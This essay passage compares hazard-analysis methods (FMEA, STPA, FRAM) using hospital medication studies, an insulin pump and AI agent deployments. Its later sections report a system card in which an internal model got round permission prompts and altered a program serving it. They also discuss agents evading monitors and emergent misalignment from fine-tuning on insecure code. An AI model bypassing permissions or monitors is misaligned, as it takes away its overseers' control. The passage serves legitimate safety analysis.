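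| Severity | 3 |
| Occurrence | 2 |
| Detectability | 2 |
| Risk priority number | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 |

The scores are illustrative and use the scales of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada, which Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) reproduce in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*. Severity runs from 1 (no effect) to 5 (death or major permanent loss of function), and occurrence from 1 (yearly) to 5 (hourly). Detectability runs from 1, for an error that staff always notice before it reaches the patient, to 4, for one they never notice. Teams multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which they use to decide which rows to deal with first. Many teams score each factor out of ten, so their RPNs can reach 1,000.

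A second team might expect the wearer to sleep through the alarm, and score severity 4 and detectability 3. The RPN would double to 24 for the same tube.

### The coverage argument

If the pump has 80 parts and each can fail in five ways, the finished table has 400 rows. The argument for coverage is then:

1. The parts list contains every part of the pump.
2. For each kind of part, the known failure modes are all the ways in which it can fail.
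3. The team considered every failure mode of every part and traced its effects.
4. So the team considered every harm that the failure of a single part can cause.

Premise 1 is unusually easy to check for a manufactured product, because the factory can't build the pump without knowing its parts. Premise 2 depends on experience of past failures. Tarcsay and colleagues say that teams most commonly take failure modes from problems observed in similar systems, and that for a new process they break the system down and brainstorm. Engineers know that a tube can block, leak, split or come loose because they have seen tubes fail in these ways many times. A list of failure modes usually has no catch-all like HAZOP's OTHER THAN, so its completeness depends on the experience used to write it.

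Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion covers only harm that starts with a failed part. One of the five hazards in Hawkins and colleagues' insulin pump was an allergic reaction to its materials, which can happen while the adhesive holds and the tube carries insulin. A patient can also become hypoglycaemic while every part works, if she takes the right dose for a meal and then misses the meal. A thoughtful team might notice both hazards, but not by working through the parts list.

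### The hospital tests

In 2012 Shebl, Franklin and Barber wrote in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that nobody had formally examined whether the results of an FMEA are valid. In 2009 they had recruited two teams from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team included several professions and carried out its own FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

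The teams did well at dividing the process into steps, the equivalent of listing parts. Both came up with five similar major steps. A researcher then spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards and drew a flowchart with the same main steps.

The two teams agreed much less on failure modes. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the companion study, which compared the two analyses. Each team listed about 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists. The study gives the overlap as 17 per cent, or 17 out of 100 entries, but that total counts each shared failure twice. The lists contain 83 different failures, so about 20 per cent were common to both, and each team missed at least 33 that the other listed. The teams also shared only 10 causes, from lists of 21 and 32, and agreed on none of the five most important failures. One team's RPNs added up to 1,165 and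 the other's to 4,518.

In the 2012 study, the researchers compared the teams' lists with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Staff had reported 52 incidents with the two drugs, of which 22 fell within the scope of the analyses. Thirteen of these were of types the teams had listed. In two of the other nine, the drug chart gave the wrong route, and the remaining seven involved omitted doses. Staff reported omitted doses more often than any other failure, but neither team had listed them. HAZOP's guideword NO, applied to "give the dose", would have suggested this failure. The teams could also have found it without any prediction, because colleagues in their own trust had been reporting omitted doses before the teams met.

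Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff do not report everything that goes wrong, so 13 out of 22 isn't a reliable estimate of the detection rate. The teams still missed the other nine. The researchers also sent the results to 56 other staff. Only three replied, but one, a consultant, pointed out that the teams had left out failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.

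The scores did not match the incident reports either. The teams expected most of their failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The RPN is also mathematically flawed because it multiplies scores that only rank things, as if they were measurements. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. For example, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both give 192, but if the first number is severity, raising it by one point adds 64 to the first product and only 24 to the second.

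This matters for completeness when a team uses the RPN to decide which rows to drop. In Anjalee and colleagues' study, two teams of pharmacists at a hospital in Colombo analysed how staff dispense medicines, and did not discuss remedies for failures with low RPNs and low severity. One team gave counting out the wrong quantity of a medicine an RPN of 40, and the other gave it 16. Anjalee and colleagues report that the teams shared 69 of their 90 failure modes, which would be much better agreement than in England. But their table lists only 24 shared failures, and the same researcher facilitated every meeting of both teams.

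Hospitals continue to adopt the method. Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026, *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*) tried it on eight processes in a Finnish children's department and concluded that it was suitable. Small teams listed 59 failure modes, including six for the use of smart infusion pumps, and planned 52 corrective actions. The results show that busy staff can complete an FMEA and act on it, but the study did not measure which failure modes the teams missed.

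All of these were process FMEAs, which examine steps that people carry out, and people can fail in more ways than a component like a tube can. Premise 2 is probably much more likely to hold for valves, motors and memory chips, which have long failure records. The hospital results are most relevant where failure records are sparse and a team must rely on its own experience to list the failure modes.

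### What counts as a part of a neural network

An engineer doing an FMEA of a language-model assistant has several possible parts lists. The table compares them on three tests.

| Candidate parts | Is the list finite? | Are the failure modes known? | How harm can arise with nothing failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and the hardware that holds them | Yes, though it can run to a trillion weights | Yes | Every weight has its trained value, and the assistant gives a wrong dose |
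| Layers | Yes | Only numerical faults | Every layer computes correctly, and the answer is abusive |
| Features found by interpretability research | Only because a researcher chose how many to look for | Partly | The feature for explosives responds to a question about explosives, and the model answers it |
| Stages of the training pipeline | Yes | Largely | Human raters follow their instructions but prefer flattering answers, so the model learns to flatter |
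| Functions of the deployed system | Yes, for one configuration | For the ordinary software, yes | The assistant finds an old manual, presents it as current, and a technician follows it |

Weights are numbers in a computer's memory, and engineers know how memory fails. A chip can stop working, a file can lose data in copying, and a stray particle or an electrical fault can flip a single bit. In one common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.504 if its last bit flips, and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the highest bit of its exponent flips. The first change would hardly matter, but the second would probably turn the output into nonsense. An engineer can write sound FMEA rows for these faults and add controls such as error-correcting memory and a checksum that confirms the file is intact. One set of rows covers every weight, because the failure modes are the same for all of them.

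But a weight's only function is to hold the value that training gave it. If the model tells parents the wrong dose of paracetamol because of what it learned from its training text, no weight has failed, and copying the weights more carefully would preserve the mistake.

Layers are larger, and there are few enough of them to list. Their calculations can overflow or lose precision, and the table should include these failures. An engineer could also write "layer missing" as a failure mode, delete each layer in turn, and measure how much worse the model performs. This would fill the effects column with real data, but for a failure that hardly ever happens in service.

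Features come closer to parts with recognisable functions. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, can train a second network to re-express the first one's internal activity as a combination of features. Some features respond to something a person can name, such as a city or a type of software bug. A feature can fail to respond when it should, or respond when it should not, and researchers can force it on or off to see the effect on the output. That looks much like a failure mode and its effect. However, researchers choose the number of features in advance, and a larger number often splits one feature into several. The features also reproduce the network's activity only approximately, so some of the activity belongs to none of them. A feature's name is a researcher's description of what it seemed to respond to, whereas the pump's designer decided what its tube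 is for.

FMEA is useful for the training pipeline because people design it and give each stage a stated job, such as removing duplicate data, collecting human ratings or testing the trained model. Each stage can fail in ways that engineers recognise. For example, a filter may accidentally delete one language, labels may end up on the wrong records, test questions may leak into the training data, or somebody may release the wrong version of the model. FMEA is also useful for the tools that a deployed assistant calls. Suppose the assistant looks up doses in a drug database. An engineer can write an FMEA row for this lookup without a theory of how the model works. The failure mode is "no reply", the cause is a network fault, and the effect is that the model may make up a plausible dose. A good control would be a rule in ordinary software that blocks any dose without a matching lookup.

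Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give the example of the old manual in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* and point out that no individual component appears to have failed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about systems of several interacting agents, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole. For this reason, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed AI coding agents with methods such as STPA, which examine how components interact, instead of FMEA.

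The failure modes of small parts are known, but most of the serious harms can occur without them, so an engineer could instead list the whole network in the table as one part. Wrong doses, abuse, invented court cases and dangerous instructions would then count as failures of that part. The table would cover the harms that people worry about most, but premise 2 would no longer hold, because nobody has a complete list of the ways in which a general-purpose model can give a bad answer. Such a list would amount to the list of hazards that the team was trying to produce.

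### Published lists of failure modes for AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans a task and carries it out step by step, often with software tools. Since 2025 several groups have published lists of ways agents fail, and some of these lists use FMEA's name or scoring.

Pan and colleagues propose an "AI-FMEA" with twelve failure modes, each listed with typical causes, signs for detecting it, and controls. The modes include changes in the data a system receives, overconfidence, unsupported statements, unsafe actions, tool failures and the loss of information when agents hand work to one another. The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detectability. More important for completeness, its rows start from types of failure, whereas an ordinary FMEA starts from a parts list. "Tool failure" does identify a part, but "unsafe actions" covers so many outcomes that an engineer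 can't work through it as she would "tube blocked". Pan and colleagues list the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main challenges for AI reliability.

They also report experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. This affects the column for existing controls. In the insulin pump, the alarm is separate from the tube, so a kink in the tube does not disable it. When one agent checks another built on the same model, the checker may make the same mistake, and a row that counts it as an independent safeguard will understate the risk.

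Two other works borrow FMEA's scoring. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) multiplies severity, probability and exposure to decide which failures people should deal with first. It scores failures that monitoring has already detected and does not search for new failure modes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) assigns severity ratings to its examples, but states that these ratings are illustrative judgements that nobody has validated.

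Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis of current agent systems and of future ones that Microsoft staff envisaged. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's systems to find weaknesses, began with failures it had found this way. According to the announcement, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team then asked other groups at Microsoft to check the list and interviewed outside practitioners. The announcement called the result a first iteration.

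About a year later the team added seven categories. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that testing had confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others, and uncovered failures the team had not anticipated. One addition separates out a pattern that the original agent-compromise category had not distinguished clearly enough. Others reflect changes in the systems, such as agents that operate a computer through its screen, and common protocols for connecting models to outside tools. A better analysis in 2025 might have foreseen some of these, but no analyst can list the failure modes of parts that do not exist yet. The team now calls the list a living document and tells developers to use it for threat modelling, not as a compliance checklist.

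Other groups build their lists from records of failed runs. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, sorts 1,642 records from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Later papers have compared it with failures in other systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private, whereas the agents behind MAST shared a workspace and a coordinator. It found some failures that MAST lacks. Three of MAST's modes, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three case studies with MAST. Two clearly fit its categories, but the third, in which agents converged on a middle estimate, did not fit neatly into any single one.

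These lists give examples of how an agent can fail, but none is a complete enumeration. That would need a fixed set of parts and every failure mode of each part, and most of the lists don't start from parts. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) criticises earlier taxonomies for not connecting failures to the components of the system. The failure modes of tubes also began as a list of things that had gone wrong, but engineers can treat that list as nearly complete because tubes have changed little and many people have watched them fail. Agents have a much shorter record, and Microsoft added seven categories to its list after about a year.

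A catalogue can still improve an FMEA of a particular agent. The team can list that agent's tools, memory, permissions and hand-offs, and ask of each part whether each failure in the catalogue could happen there. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, also allows for failures that its checklist doesn't name. Its tenth category is custom, and whoever chooses it must describe the new type of failure. This category serves the same purpose as HAZOP's OTHER THAN, but people fill it in only after the failure has happened.

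## STPA: tracing unsafe actions through a control structure

An FMEA table has no row for an accident in which every part works, as when the technician follows an out-of-date manual. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed since 2004, starts from decisions instead of parts. Leveson treats an accident as a loss of control, in which a person, team or program responsible for keeping the system within safe limits failed to do so. The system description in STPA is therefore a diagram, called a control structure, of who or what directs each process. The team uses it to work out how each instruction could cause harm.

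### The four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. The team begins by listing losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, such as a death or a leak of private data. It then lists the hazards of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas say this list should usually have no more than seven to ten hazards and should not mention components. It could include "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" but not "brake failure", because brake failure is only one possible cause of a hazard, and a team that focuses on one cause this early can easily overlook others.

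In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers (people, teams or programs), the control actions by which they direct something, and the feedback they get back. By convention, control actions point down the page and feedback points up. Each controller has a way of deciding, called its control algorithm, and a set of beliefs about the thing it directs, called its process model. A pilot who believes that the aircraft is climbing when it is descending has a wrong process model, and may do something dangerous that would make sense if the belief were true. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that anyone sends the right instruction or obeys it.

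In the third step, the team looks for ways each control action could lead to a listed hazard. These are called unsafe control actions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four kinds: the controller does not give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe command, gives an otherwise safe command too early or too late, or stops an action too soon or continues it too long.

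In the fourth step, the team builds loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about and how a correct action could fail to work. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for these scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. As Carlucci and colleagues summarise it, the team considers four possibilities: the controller had correct feedback but chose badly; the feedback was wrong, late or missing; the controller chose well but the command never took effect; or the command arrived but the process did not respond as expected.

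### Withdrawing a model

Suppose a company offers an assistant built on a language model, and a release committee can withdraw the model from service. The committee's feedback consists of user complaints, reports from staff who check a sample of answers, and the results of regular tests. Parents use the assistant to ask about medicines, and a clinic uses it at night to translate for patients. The team has listed two hazards:

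- H1: the assistant gives medical advice that would injure anyone who followed it.
- H2: people who need the assistant for something urgent have no working substitute.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example for "withdraw the model" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The committee leaves the model in service while it is telling parents the wrong dose of paracetamol | H1 |
| Given | After a false alarm, the committee withdraws a sound model while a doctor is using it to question a patient | H2 |
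| Too early, too late or out of order | The committee acts three weeks after the first complaints | H1 |
| | The committee withdraws the model before its replacement is running | H2 |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The committee restores the model after engineers have corrected the dose in English but not in Spanish | H1 |
| | The committee keeps the model out of service for a month after a complete fix, and the clinic goes without | H2 |

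Filling in the table leads the team to consider that the withdrawal itself could hurt someone, and that it could end too early. A team that was only imagining dangers might stop after the first row, because withdrawal looks like the safe option.

The team then looks for scenarios in which parents keep receiving the wrong dose. This can happen without any component breaking. The committee might have accurate reports but regard the wrong answers as rare slips. The staff who check answers might read only English, while the mistake is in Spanish. The committee's withdrawal order might reach the company's own website but not a partner's app that uses the same model. Or the withdrawal might work everywhere, but only after a parents' magazine has printed the answer.

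### What the four types cover

The argument that the third step is complete starts from the fact that a controller either takes an action or does not. If it does, the action can be unsafe only by being wrong in the circumstances, coming at the wrong time or lasting for the wrong length of time. A team that applies all four types to every control action has therefore considered every way in which those actions can be unsafe. Like the claim for HAZOP's guidewords, this is true almost by definition, and it holds only for the actions on the diagram and the circumstances that the team considered.

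Whether an action is unsafe usually depends on the circumstances. Opening a train's doors is dangerous when the train is moving but essential when there is a fire on board. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the door controller a process model with five variables. Train position, train motion, emergency and door obstruction have three values each, including "unknown", and door position has four. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 combinations for each command, and 1,296 for the four commands to open, close, stop opening and stop closing. The *STPA Primer* covers automated tools for this kind of work, so the number is manageable.

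But the analyst chose the variables. The values for door obstruction are "person in doorway", "person not in doorway" and "unknown". A passenger standing on the platform with her coat caught in the closed door counts as not in the doorway, so an analyst could check all 324 combinations without finding that she is in danger when the train leaves. Similarly, the row about the doctor is in the withdrawal table only because somebody knew that a clinic used the assistant for translation.

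Missing feedback is easier to discover. Leveson and Thomas start from each controller's responsibilities and work out what feedback it needs to meet them. If the committee has to withdraw a model that gives dangerous advice in any language, it needs reports in every language, so a diagram with only English reports has a visible gap. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas accept that an analysis can begin with an incomplete diagram. A controller or action that nobody thought of leaves no such gap, because nobody has assigned it a responsibility.

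Unsafe actions are different from hazards, and the completeness claim concerns hazards. The team lists the hazards by judgement in the first step, before it uses the four types, and an action counts as unsafe only if it leads to something on that list. If the team had left out H2, withdrawing a sound model would have looked harmless and its row would have been empty. Leveson and Thomas say that later steps may uncover new hazards and that the team can then revise its list, and an alert team may well do so. But some hazards have no corresponding action that would remind the team of them. Nobody commands an insulin pump to cause an allergic reaction, so a team that forgets allergy at the start could analyse every command without being reminded of it.

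Leveson and Thomas argue that methods built on their view of accidents can include everything the older methods find. But they also say that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. An engineer would need a different diagram to work out whether an overheated battery would melt the pump's tube.

### Comparisons with FMEA and HAZOP

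Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. All had worked with software in embedded systems. The students used paper templates and step-by-step instructions to apply STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In fault tree analysis, the analyst works backwards from a known hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it.

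STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements than the other two techniques, but it took longer. The students' ratings of how applicable, understandable and easy to use the techniques were did not differ significantly. This is one of the few comparisons with random assignment, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by counting requirements, without a reference list to check them against. A longer list may contain more of the hazards that matter, or more minor points and repetitions. The test also suited STPA, which Leveson designed to produce requirements for software within a whole system.

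Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aerospace industry's recommended process, which includes FMEA and fault trees. Leveson's team concluded that STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 omitted, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. That fits the reasoning behind STPA, but Leveson was judging her own method, as MacGregor was when he compared his with HAZOP.

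Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, who invented neither method, compared FMEA and STPA on the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. The STPA results came from an earlier study, and if the people who carried out the FMEA already knew them, that could have made the two lists more alike. Even so, the finding counts against any general assumption that STPA finds what FMEA misses. How much the methods' results differ may depend on how much of a system's danger comes from decisions and interactions rather than from parts that break.

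HAZOP is harder to rank against the other methods. Teikari's *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, reviews it alongside FMEA, fault trees and STPA, with examples from digital control systems. A review can explain how the methods work, but showing which finds more hazards requires a trial on one system that counts what each team missed.

A pilot at Google, cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), provides some further support. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service and found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, if someone had done the analysis earlier. However, Thomas was one of the two people who wrote up the pilot, and it's easier to recognise an important defect after it has caused an incident. None of this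 work gives the share of hazards that an STPA team finds, although the small study by Taylor and colleagues tried to measure this for HAZOP.

### Early analyses of AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three systems when there were only a handful of examples for AI. The systems were a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give each diabetic patient without a human approving the doses, and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The researchers found that the four steps carried over but needed adapting, because nobody can fully explain how some models reach their outputs or say in advance what they can do. The difficulty varied, and the linear model was much easier to understand than an image generator.

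Rismani and colleagues first had difficulty deciding what counts as a loss. People agree that an aircraft should not crash, but they disagree about which images are harmful and to whom. The analysis also depended on access to developers. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. The researchers based their conclusions on their own experience of applying the method, so the study shows that STPA can be used on such systems, but not what share of the hazards it finds.

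A year later, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) produced a table of prompts for analysts who apply STPA to AI. They considered each part of the simplest useful diagram, in which human controllers direct a process that contains an AI system. For the controllers, for instance, they noted that the AI may handle information much faster than they can, and that regulators may not yet have set the limits the controllers are to enforce.

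Barrett and colleagues' table does not cover systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves or change their own training, systems with no single controller, or controllers that combine humans and AI. It also leaves out the system's design and development, the layers of management and regulation above the controllers, and people who deliberately undermine them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these omissions, which are reasonable in a first attempt, but some of the omitted cases are no longer unusual. For example, Carlucci and colleagues describe a research set-up inside an AI company in which several agents work in parallel and share code and findings. Barrett and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, no technique, including STPA, can guarantee that analysts will identify every hazard.

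Mylius was the first to apply STPA in detail to a current general-purpose model in a safety-case setting. His example is a language-model agent that helps an AI company's staff with their research. He listed the people, teams and programs around the agent, drew the control actions and feedback between them, checked each action against the four types of unsafe action, and traced some of the unsafe actions he found to their causes.

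He makes a modest claim about coverage. He suggests that a team at a company with an existing safety case can carry out STPA separately and check whether the case deals with each scenario the analysis finds. In his example, STPA made explicit several causal factors that a published sketch of a safety case for the same arrangement had not addressed. He accepts that the sketch was never exhaustive and that another systematic method might have found the same factors. Comparing STPA's results with an unfinished document is a weak test of whether those results are complete.

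Mylius also began with a list of 18 hazards that he assumed an earlier exercise had identified, and followed one of them through the four steps. The worked example therefore tests how well STPA finds the causes of a listed hazard, and has little bearing on whether the list was complete. He discusses several objections, including the effort required, the lack of trained staff at AI companies, and the dependence on the analyst's judgement. He replies to the last that judgement may be the best basis available when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. He covered a single threat, and recommends a pilot on a real system with its developer's help, to record the cost and how many new scenarios STPA added to those the company already knew about. That would come closer to a measurement than anything in the AI studies so far.

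### Three methods on one AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) extended the diagram from one deployment to a whole company. They imagined a generic AI developer that uses its own coding agents internally and reconstructed its safeguards from public documents, without claiming that any particular company works this way. They analysed the resulting diagram with STPA and two related methods.

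One of these, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), works from a written description of how an organisation intends to run a system. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers can coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one by combining published safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards and laws. Where the sources did not mention something the structure needed, they recorded an absence instead of guessing. They then compared the requirements they derived with research, investigative reporting and whistleblower accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown.

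The model had 15 controllers and 21 rows, each row pairing a control action with a controller, a process and some feedback. The first pass produced about 50 completeness and consistency items. Many concerned monitoring, for example whether a 30-minute delay before a human looks at a flagged session is short enough when an agent can do so much in that time. Four control actions had no named executor:

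- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

The withdrawal decision in the worked example is close to the third of these. The example's table assumed a release committee. In the public record that Carlucci and colleagues examined, the corresponding row had no controller and no feedback, although the record did name an executive who could authorise a temporary deployment before a full audit. They stress that a company may have somebody in charge without saying so. The finding is still useful because a reviewer can see an empty cell in a STECA table. The cell shows a gap in the documents, and somebody with access to the company would have to check whether the gap also exists in practice.

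In their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses and eight hazards, and drew only three controllers: a safety and security group, a software engineer, and the coding agent. These had seven control actions between them, including ending an instance of the model, changing its permissions and writing code. The resulting table has 22 unsafe control actions. In one, the safety group ends an instance too late, after it has produced harmful output, perhaps because approval takes too long or the warning is stuck in a queue. The column for actions that stop too soon or go on too long is empty for all seven, though a temporary cut in permissions that somebody lifts too early could plausibly go there. Because the types overlap, the team may have caught the same danger in another column, and they say they listed only a subset of what a full analysis would produce.

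They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and a separate instance to group them into roughly 30 general ones. They warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and they describe the results as candidates.

The last method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is for finding harm that builds up while everybody does an acceptable job. The analyst describes a system as linked activities and considers what happens when several of them vary at once. Carlucci and colleagues used six activities, such as generating code and monitoring the agent, and reported four patterns:

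- The same policies govern the developer, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so when staff relax them under pressure, all four weaken together.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitoring still suits the old one.
- Code written by agents accumulates until it becomes the standard against which people and tools judge new code.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation of a change first, and then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

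These would be hard to find with STPA's four types of unsafe action, since every action in them can be reasonable when it is taken. But FRAM is for studying how people actually work, and the team had only documents describing planned work. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it does not apply to an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The team had to drop another FRAM assumption, that technology varies little, because AI agents vary a lot. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They recommend using the three methods together, but they had no operational data and did not check whether any of the hazards occur in practice.

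They also warn that different analysts with the same sources "would plausibly produce different control structures and different hazard sets", and regard this as normal for such methods. In their own paper, the STECA model has 15 controllers and the STPA diagram has three, for the same imaginary company, because the team chose to keep the STPA diagram simple. The authority to pause or reroute a model has a row in the STECA model but is not among the seven actions in the STPA diagram. A team could apply all four types of unsafe control action to all seven actions and never consider the decision to withdraw a model.

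### What nobody can draw

STPA suits much of an AI system. People decided who approves a release, which commands an agent may run and where the alarms go, so an analyst with access to the company can diagram these arrangements and check them with the people involved. The method also does not depend on components always obeying commands. Analysts have always included pilots and operators in their diagrams without knowing exactly how they think, and Barrett and colleagues point out that people and AI models are both "grown" and hard to inspect. As with the bank payments in the HAZOP example, the team can require a check outside the model.

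For a brake controller, however, engineers wrote the control algorithm, and a committee usually has written procedures. For a trained model, the analyst can fill in that part of the diagram only with what the developer hoped the model would do. Barrett and colleagues list a scenario in which an AI system's goals differ from those its designer intended, and it complies with its controllers only when this suits its own goals. That scenario is worth considering, but it applies equally to every instruction given to the model, so it does little to show which instruction will fail, or when. Barrett and colleagues say their framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of making a model's goals match what people intend.

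A model may also have a role that nobody has told the analyst about. The withdrawal diagram has an arrow from user complaints to the committee. Suppose the employee who handles complaints has started asking the assistant to summarise them. The committee's view of the model now depends partly on the model itself, but the diagram doesn't show this. STPA handles the problem easily once the analyst knows about it, since misleading feedback is a standard cause to consider. Finding out about it takes interviews and observation of how people actually work.

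Actions that nobody granted a controller are harder to identify, because the list of control actions normally comes from what the controller has the authority or the means to do. That list is complete for a door controller that can only open, close and stop. But Carlucci and colleagues cite a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model, which reports that an internal model got round permission prompts and altered a running program that served it. Nobody had assigned the model either action, so neither would have appeared on a diagram drawn from its permissions.

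The analyst can draw a broader arrow, as Carlucci and colleagues did with "execute shell commands", meaning any text command to the computer's operating system. The unsafe action is then that the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task. That one cell covers everything from deleting a database to switching off a log, just as HAZOP's OTHER THAN covered many different deviations in an assistant's answers. If the analyst splits the arrow into particular commands, the list is complete only if she has thought of everything the model might try.

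## Starting from intended behaviour or from what a trained model is found to do

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA all reason from a written description of a system's purpose and design. Developers of general-purpose models do some of this analysis too, but they rely mainly on testing the finished model. Testing lets an analyst see what a model does even when they cannot list everything it might try.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call safety work on an application in its setting "downstream", and work on a general model whose applications are still open "upstream". Traditional safety engineering is downstream. For example, the same humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home, where it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, than in a factory, where maintenance staff must be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

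### Deriving hazards from a stated use

Suppose a company plans an assistant that tells parents how much paracetamol to give a child. Before anyone has chosen a model, an analyst can write down the assistant's function, its users and their surroundings, and look for danger in each. The function is to turn a child's weight into a dose, so the dose could be too large. The users are tired parents, and some weigh their children in pounds. A ten-kilogram child weighs 22 pounds, so a parent who types "22" into an assistant that expects kilograms will get more than twice the right dose. The surroundings include a medicine cupboard, which may hold a cold syrup that also contains paracetamol.

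At this stage the remedies are easy. The assistant can ask for the unit and what else the child has taken. The pounds and the syrup are dangerous even when every part of the assistant works as designed. Car makers call this concern the safety of the intended function, and McDermid and colleagues think the car industry had perhaps overlooked it until recently.

The analyst could find the syrup because she knew who would use the assistant and where. Without a stated use, she would have much less to reason from, which is a problem even for ordinary components. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor for cars, on which one of them advised. A manufacturer might fit it to each wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle and each front wheel, so anyone who analyses the motor by itself has to consider every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses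 than a motor, and many of its users choose their own.

### What training can add

Stating the intended use carefully only helps with hazards that follow from that use, and training can produce others. The best-known evidence is an experiment first released in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole. Nothing in the requests or the answers mentioned security.

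As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In some, the model asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or gave harmful or illegal advice. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

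Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and they ran three comparisons to find out what caused it. They fine-tuned models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code but with the user asking for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. None of these produced similar misbehaviour. The last comparison matters most for hazard identification because the code was identical, so an inspector who examined only the code could not have told the harmful training set from the harmless one.

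An analyst who knew that a company had trained its coding assistant on faulty code would list insecure code as a hazard, but would have no reason to list praise for Nazis. Betley and colleagues, who found that a model trained this way can praise Nazis, say the result surprised researchers in the field too.

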